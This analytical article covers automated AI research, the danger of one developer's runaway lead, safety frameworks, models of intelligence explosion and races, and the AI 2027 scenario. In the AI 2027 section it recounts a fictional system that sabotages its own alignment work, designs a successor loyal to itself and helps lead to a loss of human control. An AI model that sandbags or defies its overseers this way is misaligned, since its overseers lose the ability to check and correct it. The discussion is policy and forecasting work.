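# Automated AI Research and the Danger of a Runaway Lead: The Case for Precaution and How Developers Treat It

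## The argument and the safety frameworks it concerns

In automated AI research, AI systems do most or all of the work of improving AI, including proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. Several of the largest developers are openly pursuing this. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported in 2026 that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, expect to automate their research fully by 2028.

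Much of the worry about automated AI research concerns systems that escape their makers or fall into the wrong hands. Another worry is that it could put one developer or state so far ahead that the lead itself becomes dangerous, even if the systems are secure and behave as intended. Many large developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that list dangerous capabilities and set out what the developer will do when a model reaches them. A developer that considered its own lead a serious danger would presumably include it in its framework.

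### The argument in steps

1. AI systems come to do most or all of the work of improving AI.
2. One developer reaches that point first, so its research speeds up before anyone else's does.
3. Better systems do better research, and the gap between the leader and the next developer grows. This is a runaway lead.
4. Rivals respond by racing, with less care than they would otherwise take, or by preemption: sabotage or attack before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. If nobody stops the leader, the few people who direct it may gain control over others outside any lawful and accountable process.
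5. Harm of that kind would be grave and hard to reverse, so precaution is due before the capability arrives.

Measurement could in principle settle the claims about automation, one developer speeding up first, and the widening gap. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, estimated that the top research teams have at most a few hundred people each, and that a model able to do their work could amount to adding hundreds of thousands. That makes a large speed-up imaginable. It is less clear whether one has begun. IFP found that Anthropic's own benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up in its independent figures as of August 2026. Full automation might also only keep progress going at its present pace.

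How rivals would act is an empirical question too, but nobody can measure it in advance. The best available substitute is to reason about their incentives. *AI and International Security*, a paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) for OpenAI, does this with a simple game between two nations. The nation ahead in AI can keep racing or agree to keep rough parity. The nation behind, which will never catch up, can try to cripple its rival's AI or wait. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, waiting is the better choice, because an attack would do the attacker significant harm and the loss from being behind is bearable. If capability jumps abruptly and brings a decisive advantage, waiting may harm the weaker nation more than a preemptive attack would. The case for expecting preemption therefore depends heavily on the case for expecting a sudden lead.

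The argument does not depend entirely on a runaway lead being real, because the expectation of one can cause harm by itself. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an all-out race to the belief that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. That belief could start a race or a war even if it is false. The danger of unaccountable power does require a real lead, since a leader can only use an advantage it has. IFP says this advantage would come from the gap between the models a company runs internally and those the public can use, which might give the company economic dominance or an edge in cyber operations and persuasion. IFP calls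 the risk speculative, but adds that companies have often exploited imbalances of power.

The argument also depends on two value judgements. The first is that power outside accountable processes is bad even when its holder does useful things with it. The second is that avoiding a possible harm justifies a definite sacrifice. IFP warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures. Karnofsky argues that burdensome precautions should prevent more expected damage than they cause, counting the benefits they hold back. As a rough guide, Karnofsky looked for threats with a non-trivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage. The damage from a pandemic can be estimated in dollars, but it is hard to put a dollar figure on the loss of accountable government. Karnofsky had the same problem with AI persuasion, conceding that the harm of a manipulated election is hard to quantify.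 People who agree on every forecast in the argument could still disagree about what a developer should give up because of it.

### A dangerous lead without theft, misuse or misalignment

The same research ability raises three better-known dangers. Someone may steal the model by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computing power can run. Customers may misuse the model. It may also act against its makers, for instance by sabotaging the research it is supposed to do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, discussed theft, misaligned systems and misuse by a company's own staff in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It added separately that highly capable models might give laboratories "immense amounts of power".

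The separation matters because the remedies differ. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not reduce its developer's lead. Alignment work, which aims to make systems do what their makers intend, gives the makers a more useful research workforce. Security can lengthen the lead, because theft is one way rivals catch up. IFP recommends protecting American model weights partly so that China cannot quickly erase the American advantage. Misuse by staff is the borderline case, because when the people misusing the model are the ones in charge, their power is the danger at issue.

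An example from Pruet and colleagues, slightly extended here, shows how a lead could be dangerous on its own. They imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so the following decade would contain roughly a century of ordinary progress. Three NATO countries and Russia depend on missile submarines being hard to find. Suppose a single developer's systems do this research inside its own data centre, exactly as their makers asked, and nobody has stolen the model and no customer has misused it. A rival state still stands to lose a central part of its nuclear deterrent, can't tell from outside how close that loss is, and may think it safer to act this year than next. This could happen even if the developer has no interest in submarines, as long as the rival believes the developer's systems could do this research.

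There is also a serious argument in favor of a large lead. A developer with a year's lead over a careless competitor can stop to check its work, while one only a few weeks ahead can't without risking its lead. IFP applies this argument to countries. It estimates that the United States is about eight months ahead of China, and thinks tighter chip controls and other measures might, in the best case, extend that lead beyond two years. It expects the extra time to let American companies move computing power from automated research into alignment and security. A longer lead would also give the United States more leverage in negotiating limits with others. On this view, closing the gap would be reckless because it would leave the most cautious developer with little time to be careful.

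This seems right, but only if the leader actually uses the time. The measures IFP proposes hold rivals back, so a leader could slow its own research and stay ahead. A runaway lead, by contrast, comes from the leader's own automated research, so slowing that research would give up the source of the lead. Meanwhile, the rival sees an advantage that may soon be decisive and has only the leader's promise to use it carefully.

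### What a safety framework is

In a safety framework, a developer makes conditional commitments about the risks of future models. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, describes their form as "if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", with a commitment to delay deployment or development if they are not. The capability is called a tripwire, or threshold.

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the tripwire is a model that can advise a malicious amateur well enough that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't do both should not deploy or even keep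 the model, which in practice means pausing once warning signs appear. Testing the capability directly would involve making a weapon, so evaluators use easier tasks, such as questions about biology, and treat a model's failure on them as evidence that it is still far from the tripwire. Some developers also begin precautions when a model is near the tripwire, before it has the capability.

Such policies began in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 had set off a surge of interest in AI's risks and as researchers were starting to build tests for dangerous capabilities. People disagreed about whether those capabilities were imminent or decades off. They could still agree on a conditional promise, because those who expected danger soon would get precautions soon, and those who didn't would have to do little beyond testing. METR introduced the concept, and Anthropic (2023) published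 the first policy on 19 September of that year, naming misuse and autonomous action against the designers' intent as the sources of catastrophe. The British government also advocated the approach, which it called responsible capability scaling. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to that government, Anthropic singled out its commitment to pause whenever its ability to scale up models exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

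METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) states that voluntary promises would not be enough and describes the policies as a first step that concerned laboratories could take themselves. But the policies spread quickly. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published theirs, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

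Six of those twelve policies cover automated AI research, usually with a research automation threshold, meaning a level of research ability or measured acceleration that calls for stronger precautions. They usually include it because faster research would bring other dangers sooner. Amazon's framework, for example, warns that automated research could speed up the development of models that are better at cyberattacks and designing weapons. METR's table of the threat models in the twelve policies does not include a developer's own lead.

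Karnofsky lists three standard precautions that are hard enough to need advance commitment: stopping users from drawing out dangerous behaviour, which addresses customer misuse; protecting the weights, which addresses theft; and assurance against rogue AI, which addresses misalignment. A developer could carry out all three perfectly without reducing its lead.

The omission may have causes other than self-interest, although a company has obvious reasons not to describe its success as a threat. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features of the risks that suit these frameworks: the model adds to existing danger, the harm is severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it comes fast or is irreversible. A runaway lead could have all four.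 But the Forum also observes that governments in different countries generally acknowledge the risks in these frameworks, and no such agreement exists about a lead, which one government may want to extend while another fears it. The Forum's method of finding risks also draws attention away from the developer, because analysts ask how "threat actors" might use a model to cause harm, and a company running the exercise has little reason to consider itself one.

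### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the model is also available to the public. Early frameworks concentrated on testing before public release. METR argued in 2025 that AI differs from products like cars, which can be crash-tested just before sale, because possessing a powerful model or using it internally can endanger people outside the company even before release. It asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at a minimum.

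Internal use matters most for a runaway lead, because a developer can use a model to improve its successors on its own computers without selling access to anyone. Leading companies have the computing power for this; IFP reports that they now use more of it to develop their next models than to serve current ones commercially. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the best 1 per cent of people in the field. A company with such a model might do better to keep it secret and use it for research. Outsiders who judged the company by its public products would then underestimate its lead, possibly by a wide margin.

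Scientific discovery used to need many people, large investments and long periods of time, and rivals could observe some of that, whereas discoveries inside a small data centre may be almost impossible to see from outside. Pruet and colleagues, who make this point, note that poor awareness can make a state complacent until an advantage surprises it, or raise fears that encourage preemption against an advantage that may not exist.

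METR argues that the public is entitled to disclosure even about unreleased models. Because METR accepts that secrecy offers some protection against theft, it asks developers to disclose dangerous capabilities and their plans for handling them, but not to publish everything about the model. Such disclosure may not calm a rival, however. Pruet and colleagues say it is difficult to know when revealing hidden capabilities steadies a rivalry and when it is better avoided.

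## How automated research could widen a lead: the software feedback models

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as claiming that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help to build smarter AI. Part of this claim is simple arithmetic, but the rest depends on what AI research needs besides researchers, which economists have not settled.

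### Two ways to measure a lead

Suppose a leader is three months ahead when its AI systems take over its research, which then becomes five times faster. Its rival reaches the same point three months later. In those three months the leader has made 15 months of ordinary progress, meaning progress at the pace before automation. The rival has only just arrived at the place where the leader began. The leader is therefore 15 months of ordinary progress ahead, where it used to be three. In general:

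**Gap = initial lead + (speed-up − 1) × months before the rival also speeds up**

In the example, that is 3 + (5 − 1) × 3 = 15. The formula subtracts 1 because the rival keeps making ordinary progress while it waits.

The calendar lead is still three months. Once the rival's research is also five times faster, the rival needs three months to reach the leader's present position, and by then the leader has made another 15 months of ordinary progress. A rival would fear this gap in progress and a leader could exploit it, but the calendar lead determines how long the leader could pause to check its systems before the rival caught up, which is still three months. The larger gap therefore gives the leader no extra time for caution, which weakens the argument that a big lead is a safety margin, at least when automated research produced the lead.

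Delay matters about as much as speed. If secrecy delayed the rival's automation by six months instead of three, the gap would be 27 months. If the rival's research then became only three times faster, perhaps because it had fewer chips, the gap would keep growing by two months every month.

### When a speed-up feeds on itself

The speed-up is fixed in the formula. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether the speed-up would grow. They consider a developer whose stock of chips stays constant and whose AI systems improve only its software, which includes model designs, training methods, data and the tools around a model.

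Their toy example starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers yield enough insight to halve the computing power that each AI researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. But the researchers find the easy ideas first, and the next halving takes more papers. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. Suppose instead that the second halving takes only three papers. Two researchers finish it in a month and a half, the next halving is faster still, and in the example progress becomes infinite after eight months. In reality, some limit that the example leaves out would stop it first.

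Eth and Davidson reduce this contest to one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the cumulative research effort doubles. (They count software as doubled when AI's research output rises by as much as it would from running twice as many copies.) One doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The workforce doing that work is twice as large. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last:

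- At r = 1 this ratio is exactly 1, and software keeps doubling at a steady rate.
- At r = 3 it is 0.63. If the first doubling takes a month, the next three take about 19, 12 and 8 days.
- At r = 0.7 it is 1.35, and the next three take about 41, 55 and 74 days.

Suppose a rival automates its research three months after the leader. At r = 3, all the leader's doublings together would take about 81 days, so the leader would reach whatever limits finally stop progress before its rival had started. At r = 0.7, the leader's software would be about five times as good as the rival's when the rival automates, but less than twice as good seven months later. The steady fivefold speed-up in the arithmetic above corresponds to r = 1. If the two developers are otherwise alike, then, automation widens the gap at first, and whether the gap keeps widening depends on r.

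A low r doesn't rule out a dangerous lead. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took only three days and r were 0.9, the first year would still bring roughly five years of progress at today's rate. That may be enough to frighten a rival, even if progress is slowing.

### What the evidence says about r

In principle, researchers can estimate r from past human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. Eth and Davidson use Epoch AI's estimates for several fields, with the number of researchers as a proxy for effort in image recognition. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The image recognition figure, which they consider the most relevant, could plausibly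 be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4.

They then raise the estimate to a best guess of 1 to 4, because these data miss improvements made after a model's main training and most gains in what AI can do at all. They cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because past software gains came while computing power was growing quickly, and their scenario holds it fixed. They put the probability of an explosion on those terms at 30 to 60 per cent if people don't intervene, but were hesitant to publish that number. Their hesitation seems justified, since each of these adjustments alone could move r across the threshold.

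Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model has one returns parameter for efficiency (the research output from a unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do) and one for capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all), and both must exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, the developer spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

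Capability appears to be improving fast enough. By METR's measure, the length of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people, which gives a return of 3.45. Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. The computing power needed for a fixed result has been falling about 2.5-fold a year while laboratory staff grew about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is only the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion.

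*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how strong the loop is now. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each point on the index takes roughly 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency, so the loop can sustain itself only if each point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. The paper's rough estimate for recent models is 9 per cent, based on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which are probably too high. But this is an average over a long period, and the authors think the gain per point has been rising. The estimate is compatible with Tadepalli's result, because a loop that is too weak today could pass the threshold as AI takes over more of the work.

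How far an explosion could go also matters, because a leader that reaches the limit of what software can do has to wait there while its rival has a chance to catch up. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to estimate that limit, partly by asking people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In the discussion that followed, the authors' side conceded that the uncertainty was far wider than their simulations allowed, and that very dramatic explosions deserved more probability.

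### Whether computing power sets a ceiling

The same chips are needed to run both AI researchers and their experiments. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed amount of computing power for experiments might spend most of their time waiting for results. Whether this would stop an explosion depends largely on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, scarce computing power limits the pace of progress however much labour is added.

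Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that maximum assuming that labour and computing power carry equal weight. The table adds the effect each maximum would have on a lead, using the formula above and assuming that the rival automates later than the leader by the length of the original lead. Eight months is IFP's figure for the American lead over China.

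| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum pace of software progress | Gap from a 3-month lead | Gap from an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 6 months | 16 months |
| 0.7 (American manufacturing) | 6 times today's | 18 months | 4 years |
| 0.83 | 32 times today's | 8 years | 21 years |

These figures are upper bounds, because no developer will have unlimited AI labour, but they show how much depends on a number that almost nobody has measured for AI. The same three-month lead is an inconvenience for the rival in the first row, but one it might never recover from in the last.

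Forethought thinks the manufacturing figure is too low for AI research. Factory studies mostly cover cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its average. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments, which are what research needs.

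A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, and those need more compute as models grow. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow. It estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck, meaning that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

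Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so the amount that companies bought per employee should show how willing they were to replace one with the other. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and computing power replace each other easily and that limited computing power puts no ceiling on research output. When they assumed instead that research needs experiments near the size of the leading models, the estimate fell to about zero, which means that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

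The contradiction comes partly from poor data. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for how much computing power went into research, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training. This is an especially serious problem for the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The size of the fraction is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing and final training runs only 10 per cent. Using the wrong fraction would not bias the results if the true one stayed constant, but it could if the true one changed, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

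Some of the measured software progress may not be the kind that AI researchers could speed up on fixed hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls tenfold each year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. On its own, this rate makes an explosion more likely, because some earlier estimates of r assumed only threefold. But the paper also cites experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was about six times more efficient at a small scale and 26 times more efficient with 30 times more computing power. Two old innovations whose advantage grows with scale in this way account for most of the gains in that research. Developers would have benefited more from them as they enlarged their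 models, even without inventing anything new.

This weakens Forethought's reply about large experiments. Steady progress with fewer experiments is good evidence that they are dispensable, but only if the progress came from new ideas. If it came largely from running old ideas at larger scale, progress could slow sharply once computing power stopped growing. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson says a crux is whether the important algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If they do, AI researchers can work mostly with experiments that need little computing power.

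Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. Companies could fairly easily collect better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing what they achieve. Because that would be expensive, they also propose using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Tadepalli's model leaves experiments out, so its 49 per cent does not account for how much they might slow progress.

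### Training runs and tests in the real world

Even a much better design has to be trained, which can take months for the largest models. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each takes nine-tenths as long, the total is 20 months. Either way, a rival three months behind would automate its research while the leader was still on its second run or just past it. The leader could not finish everything in 81 days, as in the case above, if every step needed a new run of this length.

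Testing outside the computer could take even longer. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. An AI system can check within minutes whether a program runs faster, but it needs longer to check whether a drug works or a factory is well organised. An acceleration might therefore be confined at first to software, mathematics and other subjects where answers are easy to verify. Even there, some gains are limited. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

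This narrows the danger somewhat. A leader with a huge advantage in training AI would not automatically be able to find submarines, since that also takes sensors and trials at sea. Cyberattack is different, because an AI system can write and test an attack entirely on computers. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a narrow system might happen to find a broad advance, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples. A rival that saw only the speed of the leader's software research would have trouble telling which kind of lead it faced.

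### What closes a gap

Recent leads have been short. In the best-known case, DeepSeek appeared to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. Figures in Cunningham and colleagues give a rough way to convert a gap in scores between companies into months. Anthropic's released models gained 16 points on the Epoch index from February 2025 to some time before September 2026, or about a point a month, so two developers whose best public models are a point or two apart are probably a month or two apart. The gap between their unreleased models may be different. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power during an acceleration.

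Automation would weaken some of the forces that kept these leads short. Imitation is one of the strongest today. A follower can train its model on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. But a follower can imitate only models it can use. If the leader keeps its best systems for its own research, the follower can copy only an older generation, which may be far behind during an acceleration.

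The Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for most of the gain in the experiments that Epoch AI discusses, and both ideas spread through publication. A secretive leader would not publish comparable ideas. Staff who change employers could still take such an idea with them, and even one could be very valuable. Better training data, which Epoch AI suspects is the larger source of progress, would be harder to take, and companies spend billions of dollars to make or buy it. Automation may also leave fewer people who understand the newest methods well enough to explain them to a rival.

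Theft, by contrast, can close the whole gap in a day. A thief who copied the weights of the leader's newest model would get the leader's progress up to that point and the automated researchers that produced it. The thief would still need chips to run them. If it had fewer chips than the leader, its research would be slower and a gap would open again, starting from zero.

More computing power could let a rival catch up without stealing anything. In the model Forethought uses, the maximum pace rises in proportion to the stock of chips. If the leader is 15 months of progress ahead and its chips limit it to five times the ordinary pace, a rival with twice as many chips could reach ten times the ordinary pace and draw level in three months. So if experiments are the bottleneck, the advantage goes to whoever owns the most hardware, and being first to automate matters less. However, the leader's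 success may also bring it more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI brings a company more revenue, which pays for more chips and data.

More computing power can also make up for worse software, but only while the gap is modest. If China's eight-month lag behind the United States were entirely in software, then at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year, a Chinese developer would need about 4.6 times as much computing power to match the leading American model. If American research then became five times faster, and Chinese research sped up by the same amount eight months later, the gap would be 40 months of ordinary progress, and the Chinese developer would need more than 2,000 times as much computing power. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, where progress is only twofold a year, the same 40-month gap would require ten times as much.

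## How rivals might race: the AI 2027 scenario

The danger of a widening gap depends on what the people on each side do. The best-known detailed attempt to imagine this is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It is still a story, and they chose the size of the lead and how each side reacts to it. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that a specific hypothesis can be worth spelling out even if it is unlikely. The scenario is therefore not evidence that rivals would race, but it shows what the argument has to assume.

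### The lead and the theft

The leader is a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which builds its models mainly to speed up AI research. Its American competitors are three to nine months behind. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is about six months behind in mid-2026, when China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

| Date | OpenBrain's newest system | Speed-up of its algorithmic progress | DeepCent's position |
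|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | About six months behind (mid-2026) |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Steals Agent-2 in February |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Adapting the stolen model |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 25 | Two months behind, with a speed-up of 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Two months behind |

These speed-ups apply only to algorithms, which AI 2027 assumes account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so the tenfold speed-up in June makes overall progress about five times faster. The figures already include the time spent waiting for experiments. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system that is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast, yet OpenBrain's algorithms improve only 50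 times faster than they would without AI.

The theft takes less than two hours. Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to copy about 4 per cent of the model from each of some 25 servers. The American president responds by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has cut much of its computing power off from outside networks. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. The stolen model helps DeepCent narrow the gap with OpenBrain but not close it, because DeepCent has half as much computing power and its research goes about half as fast. By August, China expects to fall further behind and is interested in an arms control treaty, but American officials prefer to extend their lead.

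### Two months as a reason not to stop

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. For instance, it gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as though it had been sabotaging its own work on those tasks. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. After an employee leaks the team's memo to the press, government officials join the company's leaders on an oversight committee, which hears the same arguments. The committee's vote determines which of the scenario's two endings follows.

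In this scenario, a small lead is a powerful argument against pausing because the danger is uncertain, while the loss of ground from a pause seems certain. At a fiftyfold speed-up, two months of research equal more than eight years at the ordinary pace. The loss is less certain than it seems, though, because the rival may also be slower. If DeepCent is where OpenBrain was two months ago but moves half as fast, it would need about four months to reach OpenBrain's current position.

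In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the race goes on until humans lose control. OpenBrain keeps going in October because its lead is too small to risk, and a month later because the lead is too valuable to give up. Anyone who expects a developer with a larger lead to use it for caution has to explain why that developer would not reason the same way.

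In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a weaker system whose reasoning people can read, which cuts its research speed-up from 70 times to 20 times. By December DeepCent has caught up. The president has forced OpenBrain's American rivals to sell it most of their computing power, which gives it five times as much as DeepCent. China fears an insurmountable American lead, wants both countries to slow down, and considers war if it can't get that. The two governments don't trust each other enough to agree, so they keep racing. In April 2028, some people at OpenBrain beg for more time to check a superintelligent system, but they don't get it because DeepCent is close behind.

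### How events compare

Lifland and Kokotajlo have been checking the scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress in 2025 was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75 per cent. In August 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, put it at 70 to 90 per cent.

Their forecasts have changed a good deal. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The largest revision came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this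 that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which they put five months ahead of the scenario. (Their figure covers all progress, so it is not directly comparable with the table above.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent. They now all expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company in 2027 would probably rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. This revision depends mainly on METR's estimate for one company, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. But faster forecasts have done well lately. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that over the previous 18 months almost everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little progress.

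The scenario's political predictions have held up less well. In its mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government begins nationalising AI research and concentrating the country's chips in one zone. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that this did not seem to have happened, although the gap between the United States and China was about seven months, close to the prediction. It also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI were as secure as the story assumes, and weaker security would make theft easier.

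No American company dominates the way OpenBrain does in AI 2027, either. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American competitors are only one month behind OpenBrain. That leaves even less time for a pause, but the US government could order all three companies to slow down together, which it couldn't do with a Chinese competitor.

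Even accurate forecasts of research speed are little help in predicting whether states would race, because no government has yet had to respond to a rival whose research was 25 times faster than normal.

### A model of speed against care

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a fixed capability and makes one decision, its level of safety, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

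Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, their enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could overtake it by choosing just under 0.3, and would prefer a nearly 30 per cent chance of success to defeat. The leader therefore has to cut its safety until the follower has nothing to gain by competing, which happens at 0.2. The leader still wins, but with an 80 per cent chance of disaster. In general:

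**Leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1**

With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader could afford a safety level of 0.4.

The number of teams and what they know also matter. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
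|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Having more teams tends to increase the danger because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. Knowing more about capabilities also tends to increase it. A leader that sees a close rival knows that it has to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing about capabilities would be taking a definite risk for a small improvement in its chances. Both tendencies have exceptions. When enmity between teams is low, for example, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

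Later work complicates the case for ignorance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. So secrecy may reduce the danger among teams that are bound to race, but also prevent an agreement not to race. Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge this drawback. Fudenberg and Koh also find that the firms can race forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. That would make beliefs about the risk very important, and the two sides in *AI 2027* disagree about it. By November 2027 the Chinese leader is frightened of misaligned AI, while OpenBrain's leaders have persuaded themselves that they fixed the problem.

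### When a lead calms a race

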